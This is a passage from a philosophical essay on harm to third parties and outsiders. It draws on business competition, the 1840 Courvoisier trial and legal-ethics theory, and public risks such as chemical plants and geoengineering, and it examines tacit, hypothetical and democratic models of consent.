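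On this view, a new firm doesn't need a rival's consent to take the rival's customers, because the rival has no claim to waive. Hohfeld's scheme helps to explain why, since it matches every claim with a duty on somebody else. If the old baker had a claim to keep his customers, either they would have to go on buying his bread or other bakers would have to stop offering them anything better. A café that has signed a contract to buy his bread for a year does have a duty to him, but only for that year.

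Unlike Blue, the boxer, who gave up a claim by entering the fight, the baker never had a claim to his customers' future business. Offering customers a better bargain is the most common way of hurting people in business, and it needs no special permission from the rules of a game, so Carr's comparison with poker isn't needed to justify it.

Mill's explanation also applies to people who never competed. Suppose a factory closes because a rival has undercut it, and a café across the road loses its lunchtime trade. The café's owner had no more right to the workers' business than the factory had to its buyers'. An outsider who consented to nothing can therefore suffer a ruinous loss without being wronged.

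But this covers only the loss of advantages that people hoped for but had no right to. The factory owner still has a claim that his rival not burn down the building, and a woman who lives nearby has a claim that nobody poison her well.

Because Mill appeals to the general interest, a critic may ask why the same interest couldn't remove the woman's claim whenever polluting her well was profitable enough. One answer is that a right not to lose customers would let every established seller keep newcomers out of the market, so little competition would survive, while a right not to be poisoned leaves firms free to compete by other means. Mill called trade "a social act" and accepted that the state could in principle control adulteration, impose sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous jobs.

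Mill also conceded that conflicts of interest often result from bad institutions. A shopkeeper who loses his livelihood to a competitor may reasonably complain about a government that leaves him destitute, even if the competitor did him no wrong.

### A lower cost and a displaced cost

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 units a year at $10 each, and each unit costs $7 to make. A new firm can make the same product for $6 and charges just under $7. The first firm can't match that price without losing money, so the new firm takes the whole market. Buyers still want 1,000 units a year.

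The old firm loses its profit of $3 a unit, or $3,000. Buyers save about the same amount, and the new firm earns about $1 a unit, or $1,000. The old firm's loss and the buyers' saving cancel out, so the total gain is $1,000, the value of the labour and materials that the cheaper method saves.

Now suppose that the new firm's costs are lower only because it dumps waste in a river, and that the waste costs people downstream $2 per unit. Everything else stays the same.

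| Change for | Cheaper method | Dumped waste |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old firm | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Buyers | +$3,000 | +$3,000 |
| New firm | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Neighbours | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Total | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Each firm and its customers fare the same in both cases, and only the neighbours fare differently. Once the damage to them is counted, a unit that seems to cost the new firm $6 costs $8, more than the old firm's $7. If the new firm had to pay for that damage, it could not undercut its rival without losing money.

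Economists call the old firm's loss a pecuniary externality because it comes through a change in prices, and someone else gains what the firm loses. They call the neighbours' loss a real external cost because the waste destroys something of value without a matching gain for anyone.

The example assumes that other businesses soon make equally valuable use of the workers and materials the old firm no longer uses. If the workers are unemployed for months, the lost output could easily exceed $1,000, and even the cleaner competitor's arrival would cause a net loss. That would be a reason to help the workers, but it would not give the old firm a right to keep its customers.

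The old firm loses more than the neighbours, but on Mill's view only the neighbours lose something they had a claim to keep. The totals therefore do not show who has a complaint. If the waste did only 50 cents' worth of damage per unit, there would be an overall gain of $500, but the neighbours would still be $500 worse off without having agreed to it. The new firm could compensate them in full and keep $500 of its profit. If it doesn't, the neighbours do not have to accept the overall gain as a justification. An agreement between the two firms to allow dumping would not change this.

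### Heath's adversarial ethic

The philosopher Joseph Heath agrees with Carr that competition frees people from some ordinary moral rules, but he gives a different reason, which also limits what competitors may do. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he argues that competition makes the competitors worse off than if they all held back. If runners train three hours a day, less talented ones have a reason to train four, and then the others must do the same. The most talented runner may still win, but everyone has worked harder. Similarly, two petrol stations would both earn more if neither cut its prices.

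Society encourages competition anyway because other people benefit. Spectators see better races and drivers buy cheaper petrol. Everyone else in the economy can also see from competitive prices how scarce things are, so people waste less. Heath justifies competition by its benefits to people outside the contest, so he judges a tactic partly by whether it helps to produce them.

Cutting prices by finding a cheaper method passes this test, but moving costs onto the neighbours or exploiting customers' ignorance does not. In Hungary in 1994, producers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and added it to paprika to improve the colour. People across the country developed lead poisoning, and officials had to clear all paprika from the shops. Honest producers had been under pressure to do the same because their paprika looked worse.

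Carr treated the law as the limit, but Heath thinks it is too blunt to prohibit every harmful tactic. For example, a company might advertise a food as "now fat free" when it never contained any fat. Heath thinks such advertising is wrong if it works only by exploiting customers' ignorance, even if regulators could not easily ban it. He also thinks firms should respect the spirit of regulations, refuse to copy rivals who cheat, and not lobby against rules that correct market failures. He accepts tough bargaining but not deception, which puts him closer to Sherwood than to Carr.

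Mill and Heath differ about whether competition wrongs a ruined rival. Heath follows Applbaum in thinking that competitors wrong one another, but that the wider benefits outweigh the wrong. He admits that this is awkward, because it means using some people for the benefit of others. Mill's explanation avoids the problem for ordinary price-cutting, since nobody wrongs a rival merely by offering customers a better deal. Heath's account is more useful for deciding which other tactics are acceptable.

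Heath's reliance on efficiency creates a difficulty. He points out that fixing one imperfection in a market does not necessarily improve the result when others remain. A firm that stops dumping waste may raise its prices and lose its customers to a dirtier competitor, leaving the river worse than before. Efficiency alone would then give the firm little reason to stop dumping.

A firm has a more direct reason not to poison its neighbours' water, because they would have a complaint against it even if a competitor would otherwise have done the same. Heath thinks severe competitive pressure can sometimes excuse a manager who does what every rival is doing, but cannot justify the act.

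## Courtroom advocacy and people who did not choose to be there

Lawyers also compete, but much of the harm they do falls on people who did not choose to take part. In a claim over a road accident, for example, the injured cyclist chose to sue, so she is the most like a boxer who agreed to fight, though she had few other ways to get compensation. The driver is there because he received a summons. If he had ignored it, the court could have ruled against him in his absence and sent officers to take his property. A shopkeeper who saw the crash doesn't care who wins, but she is under subpoena, an order to give evidence, and a judge can fine or jail her if she stays away.

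The driver's lawyer may also blame someone who isn't there. Suppose the lawyer suggests that a teenager from a nearby house threw a stone at the windscreen. Nobody has told the teenager about the hearing. He has no lawyer in the room and can't question the witnesses, and he may learn of the accusation only when a neighbour repeats it.

Boxers agree to the fights they get hurt in, but in court the lawyers, who have agreed most freely, seldom get hurt. By suing, the cyclist perhaps accepted hard questions about her injuries, but neither side can waive the shopkeeper's right not to be humiliated or the teenager's right not to be falsely accused. If lawyers may treat these people in ways that would ordinarily wrong them, something other than consent must justify it.

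### What Courvoisier's barrister said about the maid

On the night of 5 May 1840, somebody cut the throat of Lord William Russell, an elderly widower, in his bed in London. He lived with three servants: a Swiss valet named François Benjamin Courvoisier, a cook, and a housemaid, Sarah Mancer. The police charged Courvoisier. The *Examiner*, a weekly newspaper, later accused his barrister, Charles Phillips, of trying to save a client he knew to be guilty by throwing suspicion on the female servants. Phillips replied in an 1849 letter to *The Times*, which Sharswood reprints in *An Essay on Professional Ethics*.

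Whether the accusation is fair depends on what Phillips knew on each day of the trial.

| Day | What Phillips knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 18 June | He believed Courvoisier innocent | Cross-examined Mancer |
| Friday 19 June | Courvoisier had confessed before the judges came in | Cross-examined a new witness, Charlotte Piolaine |
| Saturday 20 June | The same | Addressed the jury |

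According to Sharswood, Phillips questioned Mancer on the Thursday to show that she or the cook was as likely to be the murderer as Courvoisier. The Spectator, which reported the trial that week, called the cross-examination severe but said it did not shake her evidence. Phillips thought his client innocent, so he was hardly to blame for looking for another suspect, but that was no comfort to Mancer, who was innocent throughout the trial.

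Piolaine helped to run a hotel off Leicester Square. A former employee had left a parcel with her, and she had discovered that it contained Russell's silver. In the prison yard she recognised Courvoisier as that employee. Courvoisier then called his two barristers over to the dock and told them he had committed the murder, but that he expected Phillips to defend him "to the utmost". Phillips wanted to give up the case. His colleague persuaded him to consult Baron Parke, a judge who was sitting at the trial but not conducting it. Parke told him he was bound to go on and could use "all fair arguments arising on the evidence".

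*The Courvoisier Case*, a history that cites Yseult Bridges's *Two Studies in Crime*, says that Courvoisier admitted only the theft to his lawyers. Phillips wrote his version nine years later, but it seems more likely because he had little reason to invent a confession that made his own position worse.

The dispute about Saturday's speech came down to one passage. On the morning after the murder, Mancer had found signs of a burglary and said to Courvoisier, in effect, "let us go and see where my Lord is". Phillips asked the jury why she should have suspected anything had happened to Russell when the other servants were safe. But earlier in the speech he had asked the jurors not to suppose he meant to accuse either of the women. Phillips found this disclaimer, in slightly different words, in four newspapers' reports of the speech. Chief Justice Tindal, who conducted the trial, discussed this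 part of the defence in detail when he summed up, and apparently saw no accusation in it.

This evidence largely clears Phillips of deliberately accusing Mancer. In December 1849, *The Spectator*'s "Morals of the Bar" had accepted the *Examiner*'s charge, but by February 1850 *The Spectator* thought he had not meant to accuse her. It also reported a legal journal's plausible explanation that he was trying to show Mancer had been too confused that morning to remember it accurately. Even so, a disclaimer can't control what jurors infer, and anyone who found Mancer's words odd might have wondered what she knew.

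Phillips's letter does not discuss how he treated Piolaine. When he cross-examined her, he already knew that Courvoisier was guilty, and he had every reason to believe her, since her evidence seems to have frightened his client into confessing. Yet he questioned her about gambling at her hotel and about whether the police had ever taken suspects from it. She denied both. The cross-examination, more clearly than his speech, was an attempt to discredit a witness he had good reason to think truthful.

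Phillips argued that when a barrister accepts a case, all his abilities become "his client's property" under an implied contract. At most, that contract could determine what Phillips owed Courvoisier, but it could not give either man the right to damage Mancer's good name, and Phillips did not claim that it did. He denied that his principle would let a barrister shift guilt onto an innocent person, and he had reminded the jury that servants need a good reputation to earn a living.

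### What partisan advocacy is for

The jury convicted Courvoisier, but his defence did some good. The police had searched his trunk twice and found nothing suspicious. After the government and Russell's family offered rewards, a third search produced bloodstained gloves and linen. Phillips asked a policeman, John Baldwin, about the reward. Baldwin swore he had never heard of it, then admitted that his superiors had read out something about one. The Spectator later thought it probable that a policeman had manufactured evidence to get the money. If Phillips had let this pass because his client was guilty, the police might have done the same to an innocent valet.

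The traditional defence of partisan lawyers is that each side has a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case, while a judge investigating alone might settle on a theory too early and miss them. A lawyer's own opinion of the client is a poor substitute for this scrutiny. Phillips discovered this on the second morning of the trial, having firmly believed until then that Courvoisier was innocent. The practice also protects people who never expect to need it. Once the police had decided that the murderer lived in the house, Mancer could easily have been on trial herself, and she would have wanted a lawyer who examined everything.

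Other defences are based on what the lawyer does for the client. Most people can't use the law without help, so if lawyers helped only clients whose aims they approved of, lawyers would decide who could exercise their legal rights. Simon's *Authoritarian Legal Ethics* describes Stephen Pepper and Monroe Freedman as libertarians about advocacy, who see a loyal lawyer as protection against an oppressive state.

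In *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), Daniel Markovits defends partisanship while accepting the unusually harsh description that lawyers "lie and cheat". He rejects the argument that the system produces truth and justice overall. Zipursky's *Integrity and the Incongruities of Justice* (2010) sets out Markovits's three reasons. First, a system that let lawyers stop when they were about to defeat justice would do even better. Second, the argument is implausible where the laws are bad or only some people can get a good lawyer. Third, an overall gain cannot justify violating a particular person's rights.

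The first reason is hard to assess without figures. Suppose that in 1,000 trials, full partisanship saves 30 innocent defendants and frees 10 guilty ones. If lawyers held back when clients confessed, perhaps only 6 guilty defendants would go free. But if clients then told their lawyers less, the lawyers might miss facts that would have cleared several innocent people. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

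Markovits argues instead that lawyers help make the state legitimate. People disagree about who should win a dispute, just as they disagree about what the laws should be, so they need a way of settling disputes that even the losers can accept. He thinks courts can provide this only if the parties feel involved in the process. A faithful lawyer lets clients feel involved by presenting their case as they see it, without judging it.

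Markovits's argument gives a losing defendant a good reason to accept a verdict, since someone spoke for him. It gives Mancer a much weaker reason to accept what Phillips's questions did to her, because nobody at the trial represented her. The same is true of the teenager in the road accident case. The argument explains why people in a dispute should have advocates, but it is less helpful in deciding what those advocates may do to everyone else.

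W. Bradley Wendel also starts from the fact that people disagree about justice. He argues that they have to respect institutions that reach decisions by fair procedures, even when they think a decision is wrong. A lawyer should therefore be faithful to the law rather than to her own view of justice.

Simon tests this with a client accused of robbery who has privately admitted that a prosecution witness saw him at the scene. The witness has a perjury conviction. If the lawyer tells the jury about it, she suggests that the witness may be lying when she knows he isn't. The rules don't forbid this, but Simon reads Wendel as opposing deceptive tactics at trial even when no rule forbids them. Respect for courts may require people to accept a verdict they dislike, but that doesn't entitle lawyers to use every trick the courts have failed to ban.

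### The adversary system excuse

The philosopher David Luban calls the standard defence of partisan lawyers the "adversary system excuse". *Legal Ethics and Human Dignity*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes this as the idea that a lawyer's institutional role protects her from moral responsibility for the wider effects of what she does for clients.

Ellmann (1990), in *Lawyering for Justice in a Flawed Democracy*, explains how Luban tests such excuses. An act that violates ordinary morality is justified by the lawyer's role only if all of the following hold:

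- The institution is morally justified.
- The institution needs the role.
- The role requires a certain kind of behaviour.
- The act is an instance of that behaviour.

Anyone defending Phillips's questions to Piolaine would have to justify criminal trials, show that trials need defence lawyers and that defence lawyers must challenge the prosecution's witnesses, and then show that asking about gambling was a proper way to do it. Failure at any step would defeat the excuse.

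Luban objects most strongly to the first step. Spaulding (2008), in *The Rule of Law in Action*, reports that Luban concludes the adversary system is worth keeping mainly because it does about as well as the alternatives and would be difficult to replace. Luban thinks such a modest justification can excuse only slight wrongs. He also denies that Americans have consented to the system. Their long use of it shows that they find it acceptable, but not that it is morally good.

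Luban doesn't apply this equally to every case. Ellmann explains that Luban generally supports an all-out defence of people accused of crimes, because the state is much more powerful. Luban makes an exception for rape trials because he thinks the woman also needs protection. By the same reasoning, Mancer, a housemaid facing a famous barrister, would seem to need it too.

Ellmann objects that these principles are ambiguous and in some respects unfair. The rape exception is an example, because an innocent man accused of rape faces the same police and prisons as an innocent man accused of burglary and needs a vigorous defence just as much. It seems better to limit particular tactics than to give some defendants a weaker defence. Ellmann also points out that professional rules already leave some room for conscience, since lawyers can often refuse cases, give clients moral advice, or withdraw.

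Spaulding mainly objects that Luban does not say how serious a wrong must be before a lawyer should refuse to do her professional duty, or who should decide. If even small wrongs count, clients could hardly trust their lawyers. If only grave wrongs count, the traditional role changes very little. Lawyers also rarely know all the relevant facts. This is a strong reply for ordinary cases, but not for Phillips on the Friday, or for the lawyer in Myers and Ohlbaum's example whose client has admitted to raping Mary Beth Faulkner, because both knew enough to realise whom they might be hurting.

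### What a court may allow and a lawyer may do

Applbaum accepts that Badland, his imaginary country of ruthless people, might be a just society if its laws were strict enough, but that would not make its people any better. A society could be right to allow something that a person would be wrong to do. The same distinction applies in Roland, where trustees do such things for their clients. Roland may have good reasons to let trustees lobby freely, but a trustee who lobbies to have poison dumped near someone's home may still wrong that person.

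Applbaum compares this to free debate. A society may benefit from having many conflicting opinions, but that doesn't give anyone a good reason to adopt a false one. Similarly, a court has good reason to let lawyers cross-examine truthful witnesses, because a rule against it would require someone to decide in advance who was telling the truth. Faulkner's questioner already knows that the witness is telling the truth, so the court's reason for allowing his questions is not by itself a reason for him to ask them.

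A defender of the system could reply that the permission works only if lawyers also use it for clients they believe are guilty. If they cross-examined witnesses only when they believed their clients innocent, jurors would soon learn that a lawyer who stayed silent thought the client was guilty. This is a good argument for making the prosecution prove its case against a guilty client, but not for every tactic that might help him.

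For example, Phillips got Mancer to say that a ladder in the yard could have helped somebody climb the wall next door. That suggested an intruder without accusing anyone in particular. If he had invited the jury to suspect Mancer instead, he would have been using suspicion of her to create doubt. Applbaum denies that lawyers can treat such harm as an accidental effect of a good system: "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people." *Morals of the Bar* had similarly held that counsel could show where the evidence failed but should not "originate and create" suspicion against an innocent person.

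Institutions can also be wrong to demand that a lawyer continue a case. Simon discusses Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor who investigated a case for two years and concluded that the defendants were innocent. When his superiors kept the case going, Bibb chose not to discredit witnesses he thought truthful and shared information with the defence. Luban praised him, but Wendel thought he had disrespected the legal system by acting on his own view. Simon replies that Bibb owed his superiors deference only if they had decided in good faith, and Bibb disputed that they had. A prosecutor's decision to spare a truthful witness seems especially easy to defend, because the prosecutor's client is the public, which has no legitimate interest in convicting the innocent.

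### Protections for outsiders and an immunity for lawyers

Formal rules, as well as conscience, limit how lawyers treat outsiders. Rule 4.4(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most American states base their rules for lawyers, forbids tactics with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden a third person", and ways of obtaining evidence that violate that person's legal rights. A lawyer could not, for example, read out a witness's medical history merely to upset her. But the rule would probably allow the questions to Faulkner about drink and darkness, because they were meant to help the defendant.

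Federal Rule of Evidence 412 protects people in Faulkner's position more specifically, by generally keeping evidence of an alleged victim's other sexual behaviour out of court. Criminal cases have exceptions, such as when the evidence could show that someone else caused an injury, or when excluding it would violate the defendant's constitutional rights. The rule limits one especially damaging tactic without restricting the rest of the defence.

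Some rules also protect people a lawyer might accuse. Barristers in England and Wales may not suggest that someone else committed the crime their client is charged with unless they have reasonable grounds and the allegation is relevant. They should also avoid naming that person in open court unless reasonably necessary. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Two Lawyers knew Convicted Murderer was Innocent*, an Australian lawyer whose client has confessed may not suggest that another person did it. Phillips could have followed that rule and still attacked the police evidence.

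Lawyers can hurt outsiders by keeping a client's secrets. Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets lawyers reveal a client's secrets when they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. The rule does not require them to do so, and it does not mention wrongful imprisonment. In 1982 Andrew Wilson told his lawyers in Chicago that he had committed a murder for which the police had arrested another man, Alton Logan. The lawyers had decided to reveal this if Logan was sentenced to death, but he was sentenced to life in prison. They kept the secret until Wilson died, and Logan spent 26 years in prison. Since 1998, the Massachusetts version of the rule has also let lawyers reveal secrets to prevent a wrongful imprisonment.

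Despite these protections, outsiders generally can't hold lawyers liable for defamatory remarks made in court as part of a case. In *Munster v Lamb* (1883), a solicitor was defending a woman accused of drugging the people in a house to help burglars. He suggested that the householder, Munster, might have kept drugs there for criminal or immoral purposes, but offered no evidence. Munster sued him and lost. The Court of Appeal held that lawyers were immune even for malicious and irrelevant remarks, because otherwise honest lawyers would have to worry about lawsuits while defending their clients. American courts usually grant this immunity only if the remark has some connection with the case.

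Fearless advocacy is a good reason to take away an outsider's right to sue, but it does not repair the outsider's reputation. If the law removes that right, it should protect the person in some other way. Judges can stop improper questions and professional bodies can discipline lawyers, but both depend on somebody noticing and caring enough to act.

### When a court may impose harm without consent

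Almost everyone accepts that courts may impose some burdens on people who have not agreed to them. A shopkeeper subpoenaed as a witness may lose a day's takings, and few people think this wrongs her. Two companies that take their dispute to a private arbitrator cannot give him power over her by contract. Any power he has over her comes from public law. American law lets arbitrators summon witnesses, but they need a court to enforce the summons if a witness refuses.

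Such a power is justified only if the court has legitimate authority, which requires at least that it act under public laws that also bind its officials. Its procedures must also benefit people impartially. The shopkeeper can accept having to testify partly because she could require others to testify if someone accused her. That reason is weaker if she couldn't afford a lawyer to question them. Foreign servants in London raised money for Courvoisier's defence, but Mancer might not have had such support if she had been on trial.

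Safeguards are necessary too, because a good institution can still do more harm than it needs to. A court has a strong reason to let counsel test Mancer's memory, a weaker reason to let him humiliate her, and hardly any reason to let him make up an accusation. How much harm the court may allow also depends on what is at stake, so a man facing execution can reasonably ask more of a witness than a company disputing an invoice can.

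Finally, people should have some way to challenge what the court does to them, and courts provide this much better for the parties than for outsiders. A convicted defendant can now appeal, but a witness has no verdict to appeal against, and an outsider accused in her absence may find out only after the trial is over. A judge could at least tell the jury that there was no evidence against her, or let her answer the accusation in public. Without some such remedy, she is harmed for the sake of other people's fair trials and has nobody to complain to.

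## Ways of finding consent in a public that was never asked

A court can compel a witness to testify whether or not she agrees, because public law gives it that power. Governments and companies that expose people to risk often go further and suggest that the public has accepted the risk by staying silent, by living where it does or by electing the officials who approved it, or that any sensible person would have agreed. If any of these amounted to consent, an outsider would be in much the same position as a boxer and could not complain about harm she had accepted.

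Suppose a company wants to build a chlorine plant beside a town of 10,000 people. It would take good care, but a large leak could still kill some of them. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, thought the most promising way to justify such centralised decisions was through the consent of the people affected. He also thought nobody could obtain actual consent from so many people, so he described three models of consent. Each could justify more decisions than the last but was also more controversial, as one would expect, since requiring less of people before they count as consenting lets their consent cover more decisions but makes it less like a boxer's consent when he signs for a fight.

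### Asking everyone

The company could ask every resident and build only if all said yes. This would clearly be consent, provided that the residents understood the danger and nobody had pressured them. But it gives each resident a veto. If each person independently agrees with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* people agree is *pⁿ*. Even when *p* is 99.9 percent, this chance falls quickly as the group grows.

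| People asked | Chance that all agree |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The company would have an even chance of getting everyone in a town of 10,000 to agree only if each person had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of refusing.

Real people don't decide independently. Neighbours persuade one another, which can make unanimity more likely than the table suggests. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse something they would otherwise accept. Suppose the plant is worth £10 million to the company, and every resident would put up with the risk for £500. Paying them all would cost £5 million, so both sides could gain. But if each resident held out for £2,000, the total would be £20 million and the company wouldn't build.

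A veto causes less trouble in medicine, where a decision usually concerns one patient, than in the town, where one resident's refusal would decide the matter for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. The law requires doctors to respect her decision, and other patients can still have transfusions. Asveld's *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (2006) calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

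The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong model for projects that affect people collectively. He also pointed out that a company often can't say exactly whom a project will affect, and that asking people to accept a finished proposal gives them no part in developing alternatives. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) quotes Hansson's objection that a procedure without a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so that "informed consent" is the wrong name for it. Häggström sees a dilemma, because giving everyone a veto would stop large projects and the technological progress that has created so much wealth, while denying it means some people will bear the effects without having consented.

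This is a good reason not to give everyone a veto, but the difficulty of getting consent is no evidence that anyone has given it. If the company builds over the objections of twelve residents, it owes them a justification other than consent.

### Silence and residence

People can consent without saying anything. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons imagines a company chairman who tells the board that he is moving the next meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and by staying silent the members agree. Their silence counts as consent because they know he is asking for it, they have a clear and easy way to object while he waits, and objecting will do them little harm. Tacit consent of this kind is actual consent, and it can permit as much as written consent does.

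John Locke tried to extend the idea to whole populations. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even a traveller on the highway, tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean, and argued that staying does not show that either man consents.

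Leaving the town would be a smaller burden on the residents than drowning, but still a far greater one than raising a hand is for a board member. A family might have to sell its house for £20,000 less than it was worth before the company announced its plans, then find new jobs and schools.

Even if leaving were easy, staying would not amount to consent, because the company has no right to make people choose between leaving and accepting the risk. A host may tell her guests to follow her rules or go home, since it is her house. A golfer has no such authority over his neighbours' gardens, so he can't declare that anyone who stays in their own garden agrees to let him hit them. A state has a better case than the golfer if it already has authority over its territory, but that authority must come from something other than people's decision to stay. Locke himself denied that consent to government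 could give rulers arbitrary power over their subjects' lives, since nobody has such power over himself to hand over.

The company might instead print a notice in the local paper and invite objections for a month. Even if none arrive, some residents never saw the notice, and few of those who did would have realised that their silence gave up a claim. Many planning procedures also promise only to consider objections. If the company could have exposed a resident to the same risk despite her objection, her silence can hardly be what permits it. A duty of fair play might bind some residents who enjoy the jobs the plant brings, but that is a different argument with its own limits.

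Another approach infers consent from choices people have made elsewhere. *Consenting to Geoengineering*, by Wong, calls this implied consent. Suppose steelworkers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for £500 more in pay. A planner might infer that the townspeople would accept the same risk from the plant if it brought each of them £500 in benefits. Wong objects that this assumes different risks can be compared on a common scale. It also assumes that people apply the same values inside and outside markets, and keep them over time. Even if these assumptions were true, experts could decide for the public by inferring its consent from their own figures.

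Another, simpler objection is that a woman who rides a motorcycle to work has not given her neighbours permission to expose her to another risk of the same size. Her choice may be evidence of how much such risks bother her, but she has not waived any claim against neighbours who impose them on her.

### What people would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is easy to find because it doesn't require people to do anything. Ronald Dworkin attacked it in "The Original Position", a 1973 essay on John Rawls. In his example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would certainly have agreed to this solution if someone had suggested it before the game. Dworkin denied that this commits him to anything, because a hypothetical contract is "no contract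 at all". Mentioning that he would have agreed only points out that throwing in the hand is obviously fair, and that only someone with a stake in the outcome would object.

Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when they treat unconscious patients, but only when the treatment is for the patient's own good, it can't wait, and nobody can ask her. Even then, what most people would choose doesn't override what this patient wanted. In *Malette v Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held a doctor liable for battery for giving blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, though he may well have saved her life. She carried a card saying that, as a Jehovah's Witness, she refused transfusions.

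The chlorine company's case is outside these limits. The residents are awake and the company has time to ask them, so if it relies on what they would have said, it is replacing an answer they could have given. Much of the benefit would also go to other people.

The best reply is that hypothetical consent may show what is reasonable to impose on people, though it was never supposed to show that they agreed. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. One could similarly ask whether people would accept the plant if they did not know whether they would own it, drink water made safe by its chlorine, or live beside its fence. If they would accept it, a resident has some reason to put up with the plant even though she never agreed to it, but if they would refuse, the company has a serious problem.

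This is a useful test, but it differs from a boxer's consent, which counts even if he waives his claim for foolish reasons. A hypothetical agreement is only as strong as the reasons behind it, so a resident can rebut it by showing that they are bad. Wong adds that if the values built into the imagined choice provide the justification, the consent looks redundant. People with very different ideas of a good life may not even agree on the conditions for that choice.

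### Refusals that would be wrong

David Estlund proposes another substitute, which he calls normative consent, in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Consent given at gunpoint has no effect, and Estlund argues that some refusals may have no effect either. In his example, a flight attendant starts organising help for the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger to do as she says, but he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks that if the passenger is wrong to refuse, he has the same duty to follow her instructions as if he had agreed.

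Estlund offers this as an account of authority, the power to give someone a duty to obey. It is much less convincing as a source of permission to injure people. In 1978 Robert McFall was dying of a bone marrow disease, and the only suitable donor his doctors had found was his cousin, David Shimp, who refused. McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to order the donation. The judge in *McFall v Shimp* called the refusal morally indefensible but would not force Shimp to donate. If a wrongful refusal had the same effect as consent, surgeons would not have wronged Shimp by taking his marrow against his will.

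To use normative consent, the chlorine company would also have to show that each objector was wrong to refuse. It might be able to show this if dirty water was killing people and the plant could be built nowhere else. But a mother who doesn't want chlorine tanks near her child's bedroom wrongs nobody by refusing when other sites are available. Where a refusal would be wrong, the facts that make it wrong, such as the lives at stake and the lack of another site, seem to provide most of the justification for building the plant. The company could cite those facts directly, without calling them a kind of consent.

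### Votes and licences

Perhaps someone else can consent for the residents. A lawyer can consent for a client who has appointed her and can dismiss her, but a voter has much less control over a government. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 percent voted no, and the station never opened. If roughly 15,000 of them had voted yes instead, it could have opened, and nearly half the voters would have had to live with a risk they had just voted against.

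The losers would have had some reason to accept the result, because they had taken part in a fair vote, but voting no would not have counted as consent. Some voters may be agreeing to accept whatever the outcome is, but a person who will be bound by the result either way may vote only to protect herself.

Children could not vote, and neither could people downstream in Bratislava. Parents can accept some risks for their children, but they are supposed to do so in the children's interests.

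Future people cannot appoint a representative or refuse one. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson, 2008) argues that there is confusion in the debate over whether their consent, or presumed consent, could justify inherited genetic changes, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. If the missing consent of future people counted as a veto, it would forbid preserving a forest as well as cutting it down. Their interests still matter, but for reasons that don't depend on consent.

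A smaller electorate can help. Swedish law lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory, and the council of Östhammar voted to accept one in 2020. The people nearest the site could therefore refuse it collectively, but a resident who opposed it could not veto it for her own household.

Votes also need to be about the specific risk. Häggström doubts that medical informed consent suits large engineering projects, but he thinks AI companies still need democratic consent. He would want elections in which the risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. Few general elections meet this standard for any particular risk, since people choose between parties on many issues at once.

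A licence, which company lawyers may point to, normally lifts a public prohibition but leaves private claims in place. In *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), two people who had bought a bungalow in Suffolk sued over the noise from speedway and stock-car races at a nearby stadium. The stadium had planning permission, but the UK Supreme Court held that the racing could still be a legal nuisance to them. Lord Neuberger thought it wrong in principle that a planning authority could take away a neighbour's right to object simply by granting permission. Parliament can remove such a right by statute, but it is then exercising authority over the neighbours, as a court does over a witness. It still has to justify this to them on grounds other than their agreement.

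### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for example by spraying sulphate particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It would affect everyone, and nobody could avoid it. The Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules for governing it, call on researchers to notify and consult the people their research affects and "ideally" to get their prior informed consent.

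Wong finds problems with explicit, implied and hypothetical consent to geoengineering. Researchers could not ask everyone alive, let alone people born later. They also couldn't fully inform anyone, because they don't know enough about the effects. But Wong doesn't conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. He argues that critics who reject it because people can't decide on it directly rely on a particular ideal of democracy, in which those subject to a decision take part in making it. Someone who prefers representative government may think it's enough that people would accept the institutions that decide.

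Wong describes two ways to choose a model of consent. One is to defend a political ideal first and then adopt the model that fits it. This gives the choice a clear basis, but people around the world will dispute the ideal. The other is to start with the particular technique and the political beliefs of the people it would affect. This is more flexible, but it gives little guidance when those people disagree about politics.

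In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research. By 2013, Wong reports, they had replaced it with political legitimacy, which requires legitimate institutions to represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

This is probably a better standard for such decisions, but Wong concentrates on whether a decision is legitimate, which he separates from the justification owed to each person it puts at risk. Suppose a fair international body approves spraying, and the rains then fail in one region. Farmers there may have good reason not to sabotage the aircraft, because the body had the right to decide. But they haven't necessarily agreed to lose their harvest, and someone may still owe them an explanation of why the loss should fall on them.

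### Mosquitoes and community agreement

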